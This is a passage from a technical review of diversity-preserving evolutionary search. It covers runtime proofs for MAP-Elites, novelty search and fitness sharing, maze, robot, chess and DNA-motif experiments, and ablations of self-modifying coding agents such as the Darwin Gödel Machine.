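Fitness sharing has a stronger guarantee: a population of ten always finds both peaks eventually, again in an average time of order μn log n. Friedrich and colleagues proved this for any μ of at least 2, using a version that scores whole populations. At each step, it keeps the ten of eleven strings with the highest total shared score. Ten strings at one peak get 100/10 each, for a total of 100. If both peaks are occupied, the total is 200 however the ten strings are split between them, so losing a peak would halve the total.

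In the more common version, each string competes on its own shared score. This version needs at least three strings, because with two, both end up at the same peak more than half of the time. Producing several children before selecting can make this problem worse. Sudholt reports that with two parents and two children per generation, both strings almost always end up at the same peak at some point, and finding the other peak from there takes time at least of order n^(n/2) on average.

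Independent attempts are not enough for some problems. Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt constructed one in which the search must complete a series of blocks, with about an even chance of entering a trap in each. With ten blocks, a single attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. If ten islands work on each block separately and a successful island then sends copies to the others, all ten fail on a given block only once in 1,024 times, so the islands get through all ten blocks about 99% of the time. This calculation is simplified, but the theorem has the same pattern. With suitably timed migration, the search takes polynomial time, whereas both isolated islands and a single large population typically need exponential time.

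### Proofs for MAP-Elites

In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied MAP-Elites with the number of ones as the behaviour descriptor and one cell for each possible number. They proved that it finds the best string within order n² log n tests on any problem where the score depends only on the number of ones, including TwoMax and problems with much worse traps.

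The proof relies on the descriptor putting only strings with the same score in each cell, so the algorithm only has to fill every cell. Bossek and Sudholt note that swapping the meaning of zero and one at some positions would invalidate the proof.

Filling every cell also takes many tests on problems without traps, such as OneMax, where the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits. Filling the map there takes on the order of n² log n tests, while a version with a single cell, which is an ordinary hill-climber, needs on the order of n log n to find the best string. For 100 bits, the full map takes roughly 100 times as many tests, ignoring constant factors.

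A map with fewer cells isn't necessarily quicker to fill. Suppose strings of 99 bits are divided among four cells by their number of ones, with 0 to 24 in the first cell, 25 to 49 in the second, and so on. On OneMax, the elite in the second cell climbs to 49 ones, and a single mutation must then remove 25 of them to reach the first cell. This does no harm on OneMax, because the best string has more ones, but on a deceptive problem it could cut the search off from a cell it needs to reach. The small grids that suit short runs of coding agents can therefore create new places for the search to get stuck.

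Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) make the most direct comparison with ordinary selection in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*. They gave MAP-Elites and a score-only algorithm the same mutation rule and maximum population size. One of their problems is maximum coverage, which means choosing at most k sets that together contain as many elements as possible.

When its descriptor is the number of chosen sets, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage in an average time of order n²(log n + k), where n is the number of sets available. It first finds the empty selection, then a good selection of one set, then of two, and so on. A good selection of three sets covers much less than a mediocre selection of ten, so an algorithm that compared all selections by coverage alone would tend to discard it. MAP-Elites keeps it in a separate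 cell, where it can later be extended into a good selection of four.

The score-only algorithm can get stuck on a simple problem. Suppose each of 11 points on the left is joined by a line to each of 19 points on the right, and the task is to choose 11 points that touch as many lines as possible. Choosing all the left points touches all 209 lines, while choosing 11 right points touches 121. Swapping one or two of those right points for left points lowers the score to 119, swapping three brings it back to 121, and only a fourth swap improves it. For large versions of this problem, Qian and colleagues proved that the score-only algorithm needs exponential time on average to do better than choosing only right points, which earns slightly more than half of the best score.

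The theorem is about the average time to escape, so it doesn't show that a typical run fails. The proof considers a starting population with one string in the trap and all the others invalid, followed by a long series of exact copies. The probability of this sequence is exponentially small, but escaping then takes so long that these rare runs still dominate the average. If typical runs succeed, restarting the few that get stuck would probably remove most of the difference.

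Qian and colleagues proved a similar result for set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together include every element at the lowest total weight, using the number of covered elements as the descriptor. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) extends runtime analysis to finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. In the two covering problems, the descriptor measures how much of a solution the search has built, and nobody knows of a comparable measure for coding agents.

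### Novelty search as near-uniform exploration

The theory of novelty search is less developed. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. They checked this model against a classic novelty search experiment but did not prove it.

If novelty search samples behaviours uniformly, it spreads its tests across behaviours more evenly than random editing does. Suppose 99% of randomly edited agents crash in the same way. Random editing would spend nearly all of its tests on that crash, while uniform sampling would test it no more often than any other behaviour. Uniform sampling ignores the score, so a deceptive score couldn't trap the search, but the search would have no guidance either. If one behaviour in 1,000 is useful, uniform sampling needs about 1,000 tests on average to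 find it, and a run of 20 children has only a 2% chance.

In practice, exploration can be far from uniform. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, tested novelty search on an artificial, spiral-shaped behaviour space. Without an archive, 20 runs together covered the whole spiral only when the distance measure followed the curve and the mutations favoured neither direction. With straight-line distance, the search favoured the outer edge.

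A large archive corrected this bias by sending the population back towards the centre once the outer region had become crowded. Archives of 50 to 200 behaviours were too small, and reliable success required more than 1,000. Because the archive helped in their experiments by making the search return to old regions, Salehi and colleagues dispute the common view that it helps by preventing such returns.

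Novelty search can also stop expanding. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) tested a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space. In every set-up with a separate population, the archive eventually added points between those it already held instead of reaching new regions. Near-uniform exploration is therefore best seen as a long-run ideal that short runs with small archives may never approach.

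### A landscape without traps

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves coding agents by comparing records of their work, along with a theoretical model of self-modification. In the model, an agent is a string of L bits, each standing for one capability or design choice. An ideal agent has every bit right, and progress means reducing d, the number of wrong bits.

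Each task requires k particular bits to be right, so an agent's chance of solving a random task is

((L − d)/L)ᵏ

With 20 bits, ten of them wrong, and four required per task, the chance of solving a task is 6.3%. Correcting one bit raises it to 9.2%, and correcting a second raises it to 13%. An edit can also damage a correct bit, but correcting a wrong one never makes any task harder. The landscape may have flat stretches when the set of tasks is small, but it has no valleys, so every agent can reach the ideal through corrections that never lower its score.

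The model therefore rules out the situation that diversity methods are meant to handle. Nothing in it corresponds to the earlier example of the test-writing agent, whose useful change lowered its score at first. Because the model has no local optima that trap agents, one system beating another in it isn't evidence for or against the need to protect agents from them. As with OneMax, keeping weaker agents alive would mostly slow the search.

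The model does show a different benefit of variety, which is that it can help locate faults. Suppose an agent fails a task that needs four bits, one of which is wrong. An editor that picks one of the four at random finds the fault 25% of the time. If a second failure narrows the possibilities to two bits, the chance rises to 50%. Comparing the agent with one from another lineage that solved the same task can also help narrow the list. Liu, Liu and colleagues proved that such comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair if the comparisons are sound. Their simulation sets the size of this advantage by hand, so it shows what would follow from better diagnosis but does not test whether real agents diagnose faults better.

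### What the entropy bonus protects against

The main theorem about entropy bonuses concerns robustness rather than local optima. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) proves that training with an entropy bonus, called maximum-entropy training, maximises a lower bound on performance under the worst of a limited set of disturbances. The disturbances can affect the reward or the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions.

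For a single choice, the reward disturbances have a simple form. Suppose an adversary subtracts Δᵢ from the reward of each option i, subject to the limit Σ exp(Δᵢ/β) ≤ C. The policy's worst possible average reward is then

Σ pᵢrᵢ + β × H(p) − β ln C

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising reward plus the entropy bonus also maximises the worst-case reward. For strategies A and B from the earlier example, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, β = 0.1 and C = 4, the adversary can cut both rewards by 0.07, or cut A's by almost 0.14 while raising B's. The reward of a policy that always uses A could fall to 0.36, but a policy that uses A 73% of the time and B 27% is guaranteed at least 0.39.

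The guarantee for changed dynamics is less direct because it applies when training uses a modified reward, the logarithm of the original reward plus a bonus for reaching states that are hard to predict. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a broader theorem that, for any set of possible rewards, there is some reward function for which maximum-entropy training gives the most robust policy. But constructing that function requires solving the robust problem first.

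None of these results guarantees that training will find the best policy or escape a poor one. Eysenbach and Levine also say that maximum-entropy training is not necessarily the best way to make a policy robust.

### Where the assumptions break for self-modifying agents

The runtime proofs assume that the mutation rule never changes. Every bit flips with the same probability at every step, so any string can in principle produce any other. A coding agent might escape local optima much faster, because a language model can add a complete testing step in one edit, which is like flipping many bits at once. A trap that holds a bit string for 10²⁰⁰ steps might hardly slow such an agent down. But an agent can also do worse if it breaks its own editing tool, because its descendants may then be unable to make changes that their ancestors could make easily.

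*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows one way to keep a guarantee when part of the rule can change. In its model, an agent learns by questioning a teacher and may revise how it chooses its questions. The guarantee holds because a component the agent cannot edit rejects uninformative questions and uses a supplied list when the agent's own questions fail. A self-modifying system could similarly have a fixed model write some of the edits, but nobody has proved that this would preserve diversity.

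The proofs also assume exact scores, but agents' measured scores are noisy. At the noise level that Rong He estimated for the Darwin Gödel Machine, about 3.3 percentage points, an edit that lowers the true score by 1.1 points will look like an improvement about 37% of the time. Such errors make crowding much worse at climbing towards a peak. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) analyses an extreme case, where parent and child survive with probabilities proportional to their scores. A parent scoring 80 and a child scoring 79 then have almost equal chances, so the search mostly drifts, and its chance of finding both peaks is exponentially small. In MAP-Elites, noise can let an agent with one lucky score keep its cell against better rivals unless the system retests it.

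The third assumption is a known distance measure, and some methods depend on it more than others. The proofs for fitness sharing on TwoMax measure distance by the difference in the number of ones, which already separates the two peaks. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) notes that sharing failed in experiments that measured distance by the number of positions where two strings differ. Edit distance between two scaffolds is closer to this second measure. Deterministic crowding avoids this problem, and the same paper ranks it as the best mechanism analysed for TwoMax when the designer can't use knowledge of the problem.

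Even crowding needs a large enough test budget. For ten lineages and 100 bits, μn log n is about 4,600 tests, ignoring constant factors. A run of 20 children would give each lineage only two edits. With three lineages, each would get about seven edits, but the theorem for TwoMax guarantees only a 75% chance of reaching both peaks, even with unlimited time.

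## Experiments with simulated robots, real robots and games

The proofs cover bit strings, so the evidence for diversity on more realistic problems comes from experiments. Researchers ran most of the early experiments on robots and games, where a computer can test a candidate in seconds or less. That speed let them repeat a whole search dozens of times while changing only one part of it.

### The deceptive maze

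The best-known experiment is the maze test of novelty search that Lehman and Stanley published in full in 2011. A small neural network steers a simulated robot that senses nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The search has to find a network that gets the robot to the goal within a time limit. Some dead ends run close to the goal, so if robots are scored by how close they finish to it, one stuck in such a dead end outscores one that has started along the correct, longer route.

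Both versions of the search used NEAT with identical settings and up to 250,000 tests per run. The control favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal, while novelty search favoured those whose robots finished in unusual places. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 tests on average. The control succeeded in only three, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in four. On the easier maze both methods always succeeded, but the control needed about three times as many tests.

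The control also protected diversity, because NEAT's species preserve variety in the structure of the networks. Its robots still got stuck in the same dead ends. The experiment therefore supports protecting variety in behaviour over variety in design.

Novelty search lost almost all of its advantage in the maze with gaps in its outer walls, where robots could wander into empty space. It solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

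However, a large behaviour space did no harm by itself. Recording the robot's position 200 times instead of once turned each behaviour into a list of 400 numbers, yet novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. Very coarse descriptors also worked. When the maze was divided into 16 squares, the search took about three times as long but still did far better than the control. Using the distance from the goal as the descriptor was much worse, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This descriptor treats robots in different corridors as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can overlook a robot on a useful route because another has reached a dead end at the same distance. Grouping coding agents by their overall benchmark score would carry a similar risk.

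Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage when they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for the control.

Later studies confirmed the basic result but also found its limits. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), objective-driven search failed in all 100 runs on the most deceptive of several mazes. Novelty search solved that maze in 48 runs, and a method that rewards departures from predicted behaviour solved it in 67. Deceptive mazes are still a benchmark, but some recent work, such as *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), uses them to compare diversity methods with one another, without an objective-driven control.

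A search for variety needs a way to produce useful variants. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports that MAP-Elites and several related methods scored close to zero in a maze for a simulated walking robot when they searched the raw parameters of its controller. Versions that searched using a pretrained model of behaviour did much better.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) challenges the idea that a search has to protect variety explicitly. It splits the score into many partial scores and uses lexicase selection, which goes through them in random order and keeps only the best candidates on each until one parent remains. With 16 or 64 partial scores, this outperformed MAP-Elites in the maze experiments. Coding agents already have partial scores, one for each test task. The only agent to solve a task would become the parent whenever that task came first, without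 anyone having to choose a descriptor. But with noisy tests, some of these agents would have solved their task only by luck.

### A repertoire for a damaged robot

In the maze, variety helped the search find a single solution. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) instead kept thousands of solutions that a robot could search after it was damaged.

The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified each gait. Before any damage occurred, MAP-Elites built the repertoire in a simulator. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, so the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The score was the distance the robot walked in five seconds. After 40 million simulated tests, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

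When the real robot slowed down, it searched this map by trial and error:

1. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, with a small bonus for gaits whose speed was uncertain.
2. It measured the actual speed and corrected its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied heavily on a broken leg failed, for example, the predictions also fell for other gaits that used the leg in much the same way.
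3. It repeated these steps until one of the tested gaits reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage: a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg and two missing legs. They also tested the intact robot and a makeshift repair, with 40 runs for each condition. Using a standard hand-designed gait, the robot walked at 0.24 metres per second when intact but at no more than 0.05 when damaged. With the repertoire, the damaged robot recovered to median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24, typically after eight trials and about 66 seconds.

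A fixed gait is a weak control because it can't adapt. Cully and colleagues made a more informative comparison in simulation, where they removed parts of the method and ran each version 480 times on robots with a missing leg. After 17 trials, the full method reached a median of 0.26 metres per second, while trying gaits from the map at random reached 0.21. A similar trial-and-error method that searched the 36 gait parameters directly, without a map, reached only 0.04 after 17 trials and 0.08 after 150.

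The map therefore mattered far more than the method of searching it. But the versions without a map also lost the benefit of 40 million simulated tests, and no version kept that benefit while giving up variety, for example by storing 13,000 variations on the fastest gait. The comparison shows that a varied repertoire is very useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from the variety and how much from the simulated tests.

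The choice of descriptor made little difference for the walking robot. Choosing six features at random from a list of 63 gave similar results, although all 63 described how the robot moved. The descriptor mattered more in a second experiment, with an eight-jointed robotic arm. The arm reached its target in every run for 12 of 14 damage conditions, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The map kept one posture for each position of the gripper, and it lacked the postures the arm needed in those two conditions. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which left out important differences between postures.

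*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes reset-free trial and error, a later method for recovering from damage that also builds its map with MAP-Elites.

### A team of chess players

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It is far stronger than any human player but has blind spots. Go programs have blind spots too, and some opponents have learned to exploit them. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of AlphaZero solved less than 4% of 53 puzzles that people had composed or collected to confuse chess programs. When it could practise from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96%. The program could therefore learn to solve the puzzles, but ordinary self-play had probably never led it to such positions.

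Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of players that share one neural network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Every player except player 0 earns a reward for placing its pieces, on average, on different squares from its most similar teammate. The reward falls to zero when the difference reaches a set size, so players have no incentive to diverge further. The team played the same total number of training games as ordinary AlphaZero.

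To solve a puzzle, each player searches the position separately, and a rule then picks one player. The main rule, called Gap, compares the players' ratings of their own best moves. Among the players whose ratings are close to the highest, it picks the one with the lowest rating, which guards against choosing a player that is merely overoptimistic.

On most of the five puzzle sets, player 0 alone matched or beat ordinary AlphaZero, even though the players had to share the training games. By choosing among its players, a team of five solved 11% more puzzles than player 0 on one set, 7% more on another, and 1% to 3% more on the other three. A team of ten, with longer training and a search 100 times as deep, gained 9% on the first of these sets but less than 2% on any other. The results for the larger team come from a single training run.

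Some of this gain could come from extra computation, since ten players search ten times as much as one. Zahavy and colleagues tested this by letting player 0 attempt each puzzle several times with different random seeds. On the puzzles used for this test, a team of different players solved more than player 0 did with the same number of attempts, at every team size and search depth. The gain therefore came at least partly from the differences between players.

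Choosing which player's answer to use was harder. The team solved considerably more puzzles when a correct answer from any player counted than when the Gap rule chose the player, so the rule often chose a wrong answer when another player had the right one. Rules that picked a player before searching, which would have saved most of the computation, did no better than always using player 0.

In matches against AlphaZero from 74 openings, the team was about 50 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to a score of 57%. Player 0 alone was 30 points ahead, and the other 20 came from picking a player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening. That method requires many earlier games against the same opponent, so it would not help an agent choose a strategy for an unfamiliar task.

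Greater variety can also come with weaker play. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) compared two kinds of archive in two-player games. Dominated novelty search covered more kinds of behaviour in some roles, such as the cat in a cat-and-mouse game, but it produced weaker players in Pong.

### A matched comparison on DNA motifs

The cleanest recent comparison comes from biology. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. The task is to find a protein's motif from thousands of stretches of DNA it binds. Related proteins often have nearly identical motifs, so a search can easily settle on the wrong one.

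Medina and Benton (2026), in *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes*, compared MAP-Elites with an elitist evolutionary algorithm. Both used the same encoding, score and mutation method, with about 2.6 million tests per run and 30 runs for each of five proteins. The elitist algorithm kept the 625 best candidates overall, while MAP-Elites kept the best candidate in each of 625 cells. A candidate's cell depended on motif length and one other property. Medina and Benton tried three options for the second property, so the table gives ranges for MAP-Elites. Each table entry shows the share of runs that succeeded, with MAP-Elites first.

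| Protein | Right protein ranked first, all candidates | Right protein among the matches, near-copies removed | Right protein ranked first, near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 97–100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| HNF4A | 97–100% / 0% | 100% / 23% | 0–3% / 0% |
| RXRA | 97–100% / 53% | 100% / 57% | 0–13% / 0% |
| YY1 | 53–97% / 0% | 87–97% / 13% | 0–13% / 0% |
| JUND | 43–77% / 0% | 47–80% / 0% | 0–7% / 0% |

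The elitist algorithm ended most runs with about one distinct motif. For CTCF this convergence was justified, because the motif was right and scored slightly higher than the best that MAP-Elites found. For HNF4A, YY1 and JUND it was premature, because the elitist algorithm's best score was significantly lower than that of MAP-Elites, which protected variety on the same budget. On HNF4A, for example, the elitist algorithm averaged 11.6 and MAP-Elites about 15.3. With 30 repetitions, chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences.

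The first column of results overstates how well MAP-Elites performed. It counts a run as a success if the right protein is the closest match for any of the run's candidates, and many candidates are near-copies, each with another chance of a lucky match. Medina and Benton therefore repeated the comparison using at most ten distinct motifs from each run. MAP-Elites still recovered the right signal far more often. As with the chess team, though, recognising a good candidate was harder than keeping it, and MAP-Elites rarely ranked the right protein first except on CTCF.

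MEME, a standard tool for this task, also found the right signal for all five proteins but ranked it first only for CTCF. Protecting variety brought evolutionary search roughly up to MEME's level, although it remained behind on JUND. MAP-Elites had an advantage when both methods could search only a narrow range of motif lengths, because MEME missed YY1 in four of five ranges.

Medina and Benton tested only one diversity method and did not try splitting the budget among several shorter elitist runs. Independent runs might have closed part of the gap. At a 23% success rate, ten full runs on HNF4A would find the right signal at least once about 93% of the time, but they would use ten times the budget. Repeated runs would probably have helped much less on JUND, where all 30 elitist runs failed.

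### Cheap tests and fixed rules for making changes

These experiments establish cause and effect unusually well because researchers could change one component, repeat the search many times and use descriptors with a clear meaning, such as a position in a maze. Robot experiments can also detect fairly small effects. Hutchinson and colleagues tested a new way of combining parents on three simulated walking robots, and 20 runs per method were enough to detect a 4.6% improvement in the QD score for one of the robots.

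Self-modifying agents can't run as many tests as these experiments did. Novelty search needed about 35,000 tests to solve the harder maze, roughly 1,750 times as many as the 20 children in the runs that Yan and colleagues examined. If each test of a coding agent took ten minutes, 35,000 tests in a row would take about eight months. An advantage that a diversity method shows after thousands of tests may not appear within the first 20.

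Some methods need fewer tests. *BEACON* (2024) presents a form of novelty search that borrows from Bayesian optimisation, using a statistical model to decide what to test next. It was the only method in its comparison that solved a deceptive maze in every run. But the controller in that experiment had just eight adjustable numbers, and a coding agent's scaffold can't be described so simply.

As in the proofs, the rules for making changes stayed fixed in all of these experiments. A robot with a better gait did not produce better mutations, and a motif had no influence on how the algorithm edited it. AlphaZero comes closest to self-modification because it learns from its own games, but its players cannot alter the training procedure. These experiments therefore can't show whether narrowing also makes an agent's edits to itself more repetitive.

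## Ablations of agents that rewrite their own code

Removing diversity from an agent that rewrites its own code tests the value of diversity for self-improvement more directly than experiments on robots or DNA motifs can. The best-known such agent is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, but the DGM uses a test instead of a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the DGM with and without its archive, and with a greedy rule for choosing parents.

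### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts from one simple coding agent built around a fixed language model. The agent has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Diagnose a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer.
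3. Let the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two takes another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

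1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor gives an agent that solves 50% of its tasks about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%. The second factor reduces that advantage as the stronger agent has children. Once it has ten working children, it has about the same weight as a childless agent that solves 20%.

The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, depends only on how many children an agent has. The DGM has no behaviour descriptor and never measures how much two agents differ, so it isn't a quality-diversity algorithm in the usual sense. In the earlier example of nine agents with strategy A and one with strategy B, the DGM's rule would pick B about 6% of the time if none of the ten had children yet, compared with 8% under simple proportional selection. B stays available only because the archive never deletes anything,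 and its chance of being picked shrinks as other agents are added.

### What 80 iterations produced

The two benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0%. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes tasks that the search had not selected on, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24.

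Most of the agents' changes to their own code were ones a human developer might have made. The winning agents could view a file by line ranges and replace a single string in it, and they made several attempts at a task before picking the best one.

In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. These two agents look like stepping stones, and a procedure that modified only the highest-scoring agent would not have built on them. However, given the noise that Rong He estimated in these scores, a small drop could also occur because the parent's score was high by chance. A different edit to the parent might also have led to an equally good agent.

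Many of the improvements carried over to other settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

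Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. When either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, the evolved agent beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only 1.2 to 1.3 points, or about three tasks out of 225. The Claude models may already have been able to work around the starting agent's crude tools on such short exercises.

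### What the ablations remove

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, each run for the same number of iterations. The scores below are for the tasks used during the search.

| Version | Parent | Agent that makes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any agent in the archive, by score and number of children | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
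| Greedy | Always the best agent | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | As in the full DGM | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always the newest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The paper emphasises this comparison, but it's a poor test of diversity because removing the archive also removes rollback, the ability to return to an earlier version. If an agent that scores 35% produces a working child that scores 15%, the search has to continue from the child, and the better version is lost.

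The greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which appears only in the appendix, always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent. It can return to a good agent after a bad edit but never builds on a weaker one, so it separates the effects of those two abilities. On SWE-bench, the full DGM scores 27 points higher than the version without an archive. Rollback to the best agent accounts for 16.7 of those points, and building on weaker agents for the other 10.3. On Polyglot, the corresponding figures are 16 and 8 points. Roughly two thirds of the archive's apparent benefit therefore doesn't require maintaining several strategies.

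The remaining third is some of the most direct evidence that diversity helps self-modifying agents, but it is limited, amounting to only four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper reports no repeat runs for the ablations. The greedy score of 30.0% would be clearly worse if greedy runs varied just as little, but they may well vary more, because a greedy search depends heavily on which agent happens to lead early on.

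The runs also had the same number of iterations but different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. For the price of one full run, a researcher could have run either of these cheaper versions twice and kept the better result.

Noise in the scores could also explain why the greedy version did worse. Some agents lead only because they got a lucky score, and a greedy search keeps building on such an agent until another beats that inflated score. Building on many agents limits the damage, even if they all use the same strategy. Periodically retesting the leader in a greedy run would show how much of the gap noise explains.

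A second comparison with a greedy system found a smaller gap. SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), which the DGM's greedy ablation imitates, builds on the best agent so far. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports results for both systems on the full Polyglot benchmark with the same small coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The starting agent solved 20.0% of tasks, SICA's best agent 25.1% and the DGM's best 27.1%. The two-point difference is only four or five tasks out of 225, and SICA differs from the DGM in other ways too. Building on weaker agents as well as the best one probably adds between zero and ten points, at least on benchmarks like these.

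The ablations also qualify Rong He's finding that self-editing maintains the supply of working child agents. The share of children that could still edit code was higher in the full DGM (51.3%) than with the fixed editor (32.5%), but it was also 32.5% without the archive, even though those agents edited themselves. Self-editing thus seems to help only if the search can choose a good agent to do it.

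### The same comparison outside coding

In the DGM, a better coding agent should also be better at editing itself, because editing itself is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to tasks where skill at the task helps less with self-editing. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the program, including the rewriting part. The archive works much as it does in the DGM.

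The main experiment covered two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward was for walking, but in the final test it was for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. The table shows the median test score, with the 95% interval in brackets.

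| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The intervals are wide because there were only five runs. Each interval was computed by repeatedly resampling five values and taking the median, so it stretches from the worst run to the best. On both tasks, the worst run with the archive therefore beat the best run without it, but only by 0.03 on paper review and by less than 0.01 on reward design. *Hyperagents* reports both differences as statistically significant. With five pairs of runs, the test used can barely reach significance even when every pair favours the archive.

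The gap on paper review also looks larger than it is. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the starting agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a median of zero without the archive almost certainly means that most of those runs never produced readable answers. The first 0.5 or so of the full system's 0.710 may reflect learning the format, and only the rest is evidence of skill at judging papers. For comparison, a human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630.

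As in the DGM, the version without an archive always continues from the newest agent, so it loses rollback too. It probably also loses the record of what earlier versions tried, because a hyperagent can normally read the results of every agent in the archive while it edits itself. The study's listed baselines include no greedy version that could separate these effects.

The reward-design task did contain a local optimum, and the results suggest that the archive was not the main reason agents escaped it. A robot can raise its body by standing tall, but it gets higher by jumping. Agents from the full system almost always wrote rewards that produced jumping, while agents from a version of the DGM adapted to these tasks often settled for standing tall. Both systems had an archive, which preserves starting points for an escape, but an agent still has to propose the right change. The main difference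 was that hyperagents could rewrite their own procedure for making improvements.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, changes how the search evaluates a parent. According to Liu and colleagues' work on the Mendel Gödel Machine, it pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade, and favours agents whose clades do well.

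Suppose agent P solved 12 of 20 tasks but its children solved only 18 of 60, while agent Q solved 8 of 20 and its children solved 36 of 60. P has the higher individual score, but its clade (P and its children) solved 30 of 80 tasks, compared with 44 of 80 for Q's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore usually picks Q. This is close to searching directly for stepping stones, except that the method can identify an agent as one only after the agent has had some successful descendants.

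The rule preserves some exploration through Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that fit its clade's results, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agents are sometimes chosen even if its average is poor. The system also tests agents a few tasks at a time instead of giving each the same set. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power below one, reaches the number of agents. If that power is 0.6, 200 tests allow about 24 agents.

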